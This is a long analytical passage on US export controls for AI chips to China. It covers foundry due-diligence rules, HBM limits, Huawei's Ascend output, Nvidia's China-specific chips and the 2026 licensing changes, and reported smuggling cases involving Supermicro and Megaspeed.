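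In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told foundries to investigate any order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. But BIS later concluded in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that chips with fewer transistors could exceed its performance limit. The Ascend die, with an area of about 665 square millimetres, was probably one of them. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC made with the same generation of technology, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At that density, an Ascend die would have about 44 billion transistors, too few to trigger an investigation.

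The foundry due diligence rule, which companies had to follow from 31 January 2025, instead relies on facts that a manufacturer can check for itself. It works in steps:

1. **The foundry looks at its own process.** If it is making a logic chip at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or finer, the chip is presumed to be a controlled AI chip designed or marketed for data centres, whatever the customer says.
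2. **The foundry looks at the designer.** BIS publishes a list of approved designers, initially 33 companies including Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm. It trusts their own description of a chip, which can overcome the presumption. An "authorized" designer has the same advantage. It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, and no parent company in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. It must also give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry passes to BIS every quarter.
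3. **If the designer has neither status, someone trusted counts the transistors.** The foundry can package the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff.
4. **An approved packaging company can make the same attestation.** BIS initially approved 24, among them ASE, Amkor and Samsung.

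If none of these routes works, the foundry must treat the chip as a controlled AI chip and get a licence wherever US rules require one. The transistor limit applies to the whole package, so a designer cannot avoid it by splitting a processor into several small dies and joining them again.

If the rule had existed when Sophgo placed its orders, TSMC would have had to presume that the 7-nanometre dies were AI chips. Sophgo could not have become an approved or authorized designer because it was a Chinese company. A truthful count would have been about 44 billion transistors for one die and 88 billion for a two-die 910C, both far above the limit. Sophgo would therefore have needed a licence or a false attestation from a company that BIS trusted.

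The rule also makes foundries vet authorized designers with a questionnaire that covers, for example, whether a freight-forwarding company is the final destination and whether anyone appears to be overpaying. Authorized status is temporary. Designers that apply for full approval by the extended deadline of 31 December 2026 keep the status for another 180 days, which gives those applying on the last day until late June 2027 to win approval. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), the later deadline should produce about 20 more approved designers.

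### The changes of November 2026

The rule's transistor limit left a loophole. A Chinese-owned shell company in Malaysia could order chips with 29 billion transistors each, few enough to pass the test, have an approved packager confirm the count, and buy as many as it could afford. It could then make up for their lower speed by connecting more of them.

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which reduced the ways that designers in countries where it requires licences for AI chips can overcome the presumption. The rule also restricts the renting of computing power to Chinese companies. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a South Korean trade press article, gives the most specific account of the change. It reports that designers can no longer use either form of transistor count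 if they or their ultimate parent are in China, Russia or another listed country of concern. The same applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS added because it sees a high risk of diversion there. These companies can now overcome the presumption only by obtaining approved or authorized status.

This leaves Chinese-owned designers no way to avoid the licence requirement, because the 2025 rule already barred them from either status. On this reading, the change reaches well beyond AI. A Chinese company that designs a phone processor for TSMC to make would now need a licence, even if the chip has far fewer than 30 billion transistors. If BIS refused those licences, companies such as Xiaomi would have to turn to SMIC, where they would compete with Huawei for capacity.

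A Singaporean start-up with no Chinese owners also can no longer use the transistor-count route and has to ask BIS for approval, while designers in countries without these restrictions can still use it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advised foundries, packagers and chip designers to reassess their customer checks promptly. South Korean companies have reason to worry about losing business, since six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean and small designers were the main users of the transistor routes, according to 이.

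### Why AI chips need HBM

A processor running a language model has to fetch the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, from memory before it can calculate with them. During prefill, the stage that handles the user's prompt, it processes many tokens (words or parts of words) at once, so it uses each fetched parameter in many calculations. During decode, the stage that generates the answer, it produces one token at a time and has to fetch the parameters again for each.

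Suppose a chip must read 100 gigabytes of model parameters to generate each token. Huawei's Ascend 950PR can read 1.6 terabytes of memory a second, so each token takes at least 62.5 milliseconds and a user gets at most 16 tokens a second. A faster processor would not raise that limit, but faster memory would. The Ascend 950DT has the same processor with memory that delivers 4 terabytes a second, which cuts the minimum time per token to 25 milliseconds and raises the limit to 40 tokens a second.

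HBM owes its speed to the thousands of short wires that join each stack to the processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote its control of December 2024 around this feature. It divides a memory stack's bandwidth by the stack's area, and requires a licence if the result exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A typical stack of HBM2E, a generation introduced around 2020, delivers about 460 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres:

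- HBM2E: 460 ÷ 110 ≈ 4.2
- GDDR6, the memory in many gaming graphics cards: 64 ÷ 168 ≈ 0.4

The limit falls in the wide gap between HBM and ordinary memory, so BIS can control HBM, including older generations, without restricting ordinary memory. A limit on total bandwidth would have been easier to avoid, because a manufacturer could have sold two half-speed stacks instead of one.

### The stockpile and CXMT

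BIS announced the control on 2 December 2024 but did not require compliance until 31 December. Samsung, which was struggling to sell its HBM to Western chip designers, used the gap to make last-minute shipments to China. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold a total of 11.4 million stacks directly to China, and that China bought 13 million from all suppliers. Much of this memory went to Huawei through other Chinese customers.

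Some HBM still arrived after the deadline. The study describes a scheme in which CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied China with non-functional chips that were valuable for the HBM attached to them. The analysts reported the scheme to US officials in January 2025 and later publicly, and they believe it has stopped.

Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on Chinese suppliers, chiefly CXMT. CXMT had a capacity of about 250,000 memory wafers a month in 2025. In 2024 it had stockpiled years' worth of tools because it expected to be added to the Entity List, but it was then left off. Raising money has not been its main problem either. China's national chip fund had put $2 billion into the company, and SemiAnalysis expected its stock-market listing to be the largest by any Chinese chip company.

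To make HBM, a manufacturer must etch vertical channels through each memory die, fill them with metal, and then thin, stack and bond the dies. One bad die or joint can ruin the stack. As of September 2025, CXMT had not installed the tools to convert its ordinary memory production lines to HBM. It could still buy leading equipment for the vertical channels from Japan, and the Chinese packaging companies JCET and Tongfu were learning to do the stacking. Patel and colleagues therefore argue that controls aimed at CXMT alone would not be enough, because other Chinese companies can take over individual steps.

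China's negotiators seem to agree that memory is the tighter constraint. In 2025 trade talks, they asked the United States to relax its export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines.

CXMT's progress since then has been slower than its size would suggest. In November 2026 no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei was shipping chips with HBM under its own name, but had not said who made the memory. The memory shortage has also raised prices. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that by September the quoted price of an Ascend 950DT card had risen 20 to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255). Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000 when it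 calculated that Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as the 950DT. At the September price, the ratio is more than six if the B300 still costs about $40,000.

### Huawei's own memory designs

Huawei has responded by using HBM only where it matters most. The 950PR, which went into mass production in early 2026, is meant for prefill, where slower memory does less harm. According to *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*, from the investment newsletter Convequity, Huawei calls the chip's memory HiBL 1.0 and describes it as its own version of HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to LPDDR, the cheaper memory used in phones and laptops, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. A purported photograph of the chip supports this, since it shows the memory modules too far from the processor to be HBM. The 950PR has as much memory as the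 older 910C but half the bandwidth.

Huawei also used smaller dies in the 950, which has two of about 400 square millimetres each, compared with 665 for those in the 910C. Epoch AI suggests that Huawei did this to get more working dies from SMIC. More of the smaller dies fit on each wafer, and at a defect rate that leaves 26% of the larger dies working, about 45% of the smaller ones would work.

Huawei's researchers will describe a more ambitious memory design at a chip conference in February 2027, according to *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026). It is a custom HBM stack with a 4,096-bit connection to the processor, twice the width of the current industry standard, HBM4. Bandwidth is the number of wires multiplied by the speed of each, so with twice as many wires, each can run at half the speed and the bandwidth stays the same. That would help Huawei, whose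 suppliers are behind the leaders in memory technology. But the design bonds five layers of whole wafers directly together, which is difficult, and a conference paper does not show that anyone can manufacture it in quantity. Meanwhile, Huawei has told prospective customers for its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to find their own HBM.

### Dies or memory: which runs out first

A 910C needs two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM. Leaving aside packaging losses, Huawei's output is therefore the smaller of two numbers:

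chips = the lower of (dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)

With the foreign stockpiles alone, the dies would have run out first:

- 2.9 million TSMC dies ÷ 2 = 1.45 million chips
- 13 million HBM stacks ÷ 8 ≈ 1.6 million chips

SMIC's growth changed that. Patel and colleagues estimated its capacity for 7-nanometre and finer chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. If SMIC gave all of it to Huawei, they calculated, it could make enough dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. They expected CXMT to make only about 2 million HBM stacks that year:

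- more than 10 million SMIC dies ÷ 2 = more than 5 million chips
- 2 million CXMT stacks ÷ 8 = 250,000 chips

In this situation, another million HBM stacks would let Huawei make 125,000 more chips, while another million dies would not increase its output. The calculation assumes that SMIC stops making advanced phone processors, which it would not do, but even a tenth of its capacity would supply twice as many dies as the memory could support. HBM smuggling matters so much to enforcement because smuggled stacks let Huawei use dies that it could not otherwise sell.

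### How many Ascend chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's supply of Ascend chips in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000 and called his figure "significantly off the mark". Epoch AI also estimated about 800,000. The TSMC dies may account for part of the gap, since they add to Huawei's shipments but not to China's own manufacturing capacity.

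For 2026, Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million chips, nearly twice as many as in 2025. It builds the total from the memory available for each model:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Remaining Samsung stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, another Chinese manufacturer | 240,000 |
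| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei itself expected to ship 1.5 million. This adds only limited support to Epoch AI's similar total, because half of that total, the figure for the 950PR, also comes from Huawei's plans, as reported in the press. If Huawei falls short of its plans, both numbers will be too high.

A year earlier, Patel and colleagues had forecast that production would fall in 2026, to around 300,000 chips, if no more HBM was smuggled in. The two estimates are closer than they appear. Both allow for roughly 250,000 chips with Chinese HBM. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI thinks enough remained for several hundred thousand more 910Cs. The largest difference is that Epoch AI counts the 950PR, which uses slower memory. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable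 for leading language models, but Huawei found a use for it by dividing the work between two kinds of chip. Without the 950PR, Epoch AI's figures also show a small fall in production, from 800,000 chips to 750,000.

An older projection is lower. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend range, according to Particle.news. Those dies would be enough for 800,000 two-die chips, whereas Epoch AI's total requires 3 million. The projection included dies Huawei already held and its own guesses about how many would fail, according to an article reproduced by IEEE ComSoc. In September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

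Unit counts also overstate Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's, because its chips are much slower. Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million Ascends into 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia's 2026 output. Huawei's total is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's share could stay around 1% through 2028. Epoch AI expects the gap in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows, but by then the slower processors will hold Huawei back more.

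The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are the most doubtful part of the 2026 estimate. Epoch AI assumes each carries 96 gigabytes, so CXMT and XMC would have to deliver about 23 million gigabytes of working HBM within the year. Downing found that no Chinese company had reached volume production by late November, which suggests they will deliver less, unless Huawei's unnamed supplier is making up the difference.

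## Performance limits and the chips Nvidia made for China

Besides Huawei's chips, Chinese AI developers have been able to buy chips that Nvidia designed to fall just below American performance limits. BIS set such limits in 2022, replaced them in 2023 and in 2026 created a way to sell China chips that exceeded them. Each version used different measures of a chip, and Nvidia changed the chips it made for China to fit.

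### How BIS measures a chip

BIS relies mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which the October 2023 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions a second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of the work of training or running an AI model. The industry counts each step as two operations, which explains the 2 in the formula. Datasheets already include that doubling, so TPP is in practice the advertised speed multiplied by the number of bits in each input. For Nvidia's H100:

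- with 16-bit numbers: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- with 8-bit numbers: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The H100 works twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the two results match. If they differed, the rule would use the higher one. Nvidia also advertises doubled speeds for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but the rule doesn't count those speeds.

The other measure is performance density:

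performance density = TPP ÷ area of the logic dies in square millimetres

The H100's die covers 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4. BIS added this measure because a limit on TPP alone would be easy to avoid. A designer could make small, efficient chips that each stayed under the limit, and customers could buy more of them.

BIS has since applied TPP to whole data centres. Its November 2026 rule on rented computing power applies above a total of 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

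### The 2022 limits: A800 and H800

The October 2022 rule combined an early version of TPP with a limit on interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. A chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both 4,800 TPP and 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 had 4,992 TPP and exactly 600 gigabytes a second, and the newer H100 easily exceeded both limits.

Nvidia needed to get under only one of the limits, and it chose to reduce the interconnect speed. The A800, released in November 2022, calculates as fast as the A100 but exchanges data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 followed in 2023, with the same calculating speed as the H100 but a data rate cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second.

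A slower interconnect mainly affects training, in which thousands of chips each do part of the work and repeatedly combine their results. Each exchange between H800s takes 2.25 times as long as between H100s. But programmers can avoid much of the delay by having a chip calculate one batch while it exchanges the results of another. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024. Under the 2022 limit, Chinese developers therefore had to do some extra engineering but kept nearly all of the computing power.

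### The 2023 limits: H20

In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect limit and set these thresholds for data-centre chips:

| TPP | Performance density | What an exporter to China needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | a licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | a licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | a licence, or advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | a licence, or advance notice to BIS |

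The A800 and H800 now needed licences because Nvidia had never reduced their TPP. Its next Chinese product, the H20, uses the H100's die with most of its calculating capacity disabled:

- TPP: 148 × 16 = 2,368
- performance density: 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20 falls narrowly outside every line of the table. Its density is well above 1.6, so it would have met the third line if its TPP had reached 2,400. It would have met the fourth if its die had been smaller than 740 square millimetres, because its density would then have reached 3.2. Nvidia therefore had to use a die nearly as large as the H100's for a chip with 15% of the H100's peak speed.

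### Why the H20 was weak for training but strong for running models

None of the 2023 thresholds covered memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 in the original H100, and a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35. Nvidia also restored the interconnect speed, which BIS no longer limited, to 900 gigabytes a second.

Training depends heavily on computing speed, and the H100 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20. A training run that takes 30 days on a cluster of H100s would take about 200 days on the same number of H20s, if both ran at the same fraction of their peak speed.

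Generating text depends more on memory speed than on computing speed, as with Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. When serving one user and reading 70 gigabytes of parameters for each token, an H100 can produce at most 48 tokens a second and an H20 at most 57.

The comparison changes when many users share a chip, because the chip can then use each parameter it fetches for all of them. An H20 can do about 37 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, against 295 for an H100. If parameters are 16-bit and are the only data read from memory, the H20 stays ahead until about 44 users share the chip, after which the H100 is faster because it calculates more quickly. In practice the chip must also fetch a separate record of each user's conversation, which favours the H20's faster memory, especially in long conversations.

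This strength became more valuable from late 2024, when developers began building models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Those models generate far more tokens per question, both in use and during parts of their training. By then, a chip that BIS had treated as too slow to restrict was well suited to a large share of AI work.

### The rule reaches a graphics card

The 2023 rule also affected people who play computer games. It exempts chips that nobody designs or markets for data centres, but only if their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's fastest gaming card of the time, the RTX 4090, was above that:

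- RTX 4090: 330.3 × 16 ≈ 5,285
- RTX 4090D: 294.2 × 16 ≈ 4,707

Nvidia made the 4090D for China by disabling about a ninth of the 4090's processing cores, and said it ran games about 5% slower. The exemption depends on how a company designs and sells a card. The 4090D's die measures about 609 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density of about 7.7. If Nvidia sold the same card for data centres, it would need a licence under the second line of the table.

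### From a licence requirement to a share of the revenue

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. This closed the gap in the 2023 thresholds without changing the published rule. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

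The administration reversed itself in July 2025 and said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Critics objected that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The arrangement raised little money. Beijing discouraged purchases and accused Nvidia of building hidden controls into the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter ending in October 2025.

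On 8 December 2025 President Trump went much further and said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. The H200 has the same calculating speed as the H100 and 141 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second. Its TPP is 6.7 times the H20's and more than three times the main 2023 limit.

### The January 2026 rule

BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The licence requirement stayed, but BIS replaced its presumption of denial with a case-by-case review for chips below two limits: 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of total memory bandwidth. The higher ceilings admit the best chips of the generation before Nvidia's Blackwell and keep Blackwell out:

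| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | no |

To get that review, the exporter has to certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. It must also show that the buyer is not a military user and that it screens anyone who rents the chips remotely.

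The rule caps the total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau at half the total TPP of the same product that its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. Since every H200 has the same TPP, this limits the number of chips. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American customers, it may ship up to 500,000 to China and Macau. The count starts at the product's launch, so American purchases from before the rule increase the allowance.

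Every shipment must also pass through a testing laboratory that is located and headquartered in the United States and has no financial stake in the deal. The laboratory tests a sample from each batch to confirm that the chips are no faster than the application states. Direct exports to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial, so an H200 that TSMC makes in Taiwan has to travel to the United States before it can go to China.

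That detour lets the government collect its 25%. The January rule contains no charge. Instead, the government collects a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). An import tariff also avoids the constitutional objection to the 15% deal, at least in theory.

### What reached China

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Deliveries were slow because Beijing was limiting imports. In mid-July 2026 they were still negligible, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips in August. Each was understood to have American permission for up to 100,000, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200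 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) put the number of Nvidia chips stored in Hong Kong at about 600,000, citing two unnamed people. Hong Kong counts as part of China under US export rules but has its own customs border with the mainland, so chips can be shipped there with US permission and stored until Beijing approves their import.

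The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, that is about 80,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Most of the chips in Hong Kong may have been stock that Nvidia had not yet counted as sold, or the sources' figure may be too high. The estimate of 80,000 is more consistent with the reports of about 10,000 chips for each of several buyers.

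On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also left these sales out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

### Should the United States sell?

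The argument for selling is that Nvidia's chips tie Chinese developers to its CUDA toolkit, whereas buying from Huawei instead funds Huawei's next design and gives programmers a reason to improve Huawei's software. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made this case for the H20 in 2025. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

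Beijing's behaviour is the best evidence for this view. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the same outlet that the Chinese government would rather build demand for domestic chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. It is turning away hardware that Chinese companies badly want, which makes sense only if it thinks Nvidia's sales would hold back Chinese chipmakers. But this also makes the strategy hard to carry out, because the United States cannot make Chinese developers dependent on chips that Beijing keeps out. Those developers also still use CUDA on Nvidia chips that they rent abroad or get from smugglers, so licensed sales are not the only thing tying them to CUDA.

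Supporters of sales also say the revenue pays for American research. China provided about $17 billion, or 13%, of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025. Since then, demand elsewhere has more than made up for the lost Chinese revenue. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026, and licensed Chinese sales made up about 2% of that. Its operating expenses, which include research, rose from $5.8 billion to $9.2 billion in a year. The argument may be stronger for companies with fewer other customers.

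Opponents of selling the chips argue that China is short of computing power and the chips would relieve the shortage. Prices support this. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) found that a Chinese university had agreed in October to pay 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) for each of two H200 cards. It also reported that a quote for an eight-chip server on the mainland had roughly tripled in a year, although a quote doesn't show that anyone paid that price.

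The 600,000 H200 chips reported in Hong Kong are a large quantity by Chinese standards. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so they would equal about 68% of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's entire 2026 output. Each H200 contains six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so the Hong Kong stock used 3.6 million stacks during a worldwide shortage, regardless of what exporters certified about American orders.

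Selling H200s to China now would give it much more computing power and take few customers from Huawei. Limited memory supply keeps Huawei's output below demand, so it would probably sell every Ascend it makes even if Nvidia returned. If Chinese memory production grows as Epoch AI expects, the case for selling will become stronger because the two companies will compete more directly.

For training, 600,000 of the reduced H20 chips would add only about 90,000 H100-equivalents, but would still keep their buyers on CUDA. For generating text, each H20 could do nearly as much as an H100, or more, depending on how many users shared it. A future limit meant to allow sales without giving much help to Chinese AI companies would have to cover memory bandwidth as well as TPP, and cap bandwidth well below the January rule's 6,500 gigabytes a second.

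The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) lists the act among the measures in the defence bill, which is awaiting a vote on 9 December.

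## Smuggling and rented computing power abroad

Chinese companies can also use restricted Nvidia chips without a licensed sale. Smugglers bring chips into China through other countries, and Chinese AI developers rent chips that stay in data centres abroad. Smuggling has always been illegal, but renting was mostly legal until 19 November 2026, when BIS began to require licences for the chips used in large rentals.

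### How chips change hands

Nvidia sells some of its chips directly to the companies that use them. The rest pass through a chain of other firms, described in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and Lenovo build the chips into computers, some of which go to a few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. The distributors rarely deal with final customers and sell through a worldwide network of smaller resellers.

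US export law applies to every resale. A Malaysian reseller who sends an Nvidia server to Shenzhen without a licence breaks American law even if no American took part. But each resale makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Nvidia or a server maker is liable for what a later owner does only if it had "knowledge" that its buyer meant to divert the chips. Sellers can't escape liability by choosing not to look, because they must ask questions when they see a red flag, but a manufacturer three sales away from the smuggler may never see one.

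A reseller that knowingly smuggles chips may be hard to prosecute from the United States. BIS can impose a civil penalty on a foreign company on its own, but a criminal case usually depends on another country arresting and extraditing the suspect. Investigators also need foreign cooperation to see the company's records. The profits from smuggling are large. A Chinese university agreed to pay $65,000 for each H200, which would leave intermediaries $35,000 to share on a chip that cost $30,000.

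### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Supermicro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The Justice Department alleges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro allegedly assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to that company, which repackaged them and sent them on to China.

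The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The most specific allegation is that at least $510 million of them were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025, though press reports often treat the full $2.5 billion as smuggled. If a server with eight AI chips costs about $400,000, $510 million buys roughly 1,300 servers, or 10,000 chips, and $2.5 billion buys about 50,000 chips.

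Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, and they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors say the defendants responded with false documents and showed auditors thousands of non-working replicas when the real servers were already in China. Some of the replicas were allegedly used again for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. If the allegations are true, counting machines in a warehouse is a weak check, and inspectors need to confirm that the machines work.

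Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw denies the charges. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. No court has ruled on the allegations against Liaw or Chang. Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive said the individuals had deceived the company. Supermicro cut ties with them, and its independent directors opened an investigation.

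On 8 December prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment that added a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao, Liaw and Chang diverted servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, among others. Megaspeed is also the company at the centre of Nvidia's own troubles.

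### Megaspeed and Nvidia's change of position

Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, was once a large Nvidia customer. Its deals with Nvidia reportedly came to $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), which would buy about 240,000 chips at $400,000 for eight. US authorities have been investigating whether Megaspeed sent some of its Nvidia chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing and is not a defendant in the December indictment.

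Nvidia long maintained that nobody was smuggling its advanced chips into China. In May 2025 Jensen Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of diversion, and pointed out that Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tons. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). He blamed leaks along a supply chain of many companies, each of which has to comply with the law.

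Huang did not concede that Megaspeed was one of those leaks. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. His claim is about what Nvidia believed, which is also what the legal test of "knowledge" depends on.

Huang's earlier statement looks careless at best, because he already knew of a US government investigation into Megaspeed when he said in May 2025 that there was no evidence. He testified that he learned of the investigation in 2024, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). An investigation is not proof, but Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. Huang testified that Nvidia's inspectors had the impression that Megaspeed "did not want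 us to look at some of the boxes", according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of lying, and he replied that he had said what he believed.

Huang did not say how many chips have been smuggled, so his testimony shows only that smuggling happens. It may still matter in future cases, because a company whose chief executive has described the smuggling under oath will find it harder to claim that it saw no reason to question a suspicious buyer.

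### How much hardware has reached China

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so estimates rely on indirect evidence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published one of the first careful estimates in June 2025. Drawing largely on press reports about smuggling operations, it estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders had little information about the trade.

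SemiAnalysis compares the number of Nvidia chips leaving the countries that make them with the number it can find in data centres outside China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, say that more chips have left than the firm can find for as long as it has kept track. They conclude that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity ended up in China. 1.5 gigawatts would run a little over a million H100s, if each takes 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and the cooling, or 750,000 of the newer Blackwell chips at 2 kilowatts each.

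Outsiders cannot check that total because it depends on private sources and on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. Nanos and colleagues also cite public customs statistics as evidence. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China.

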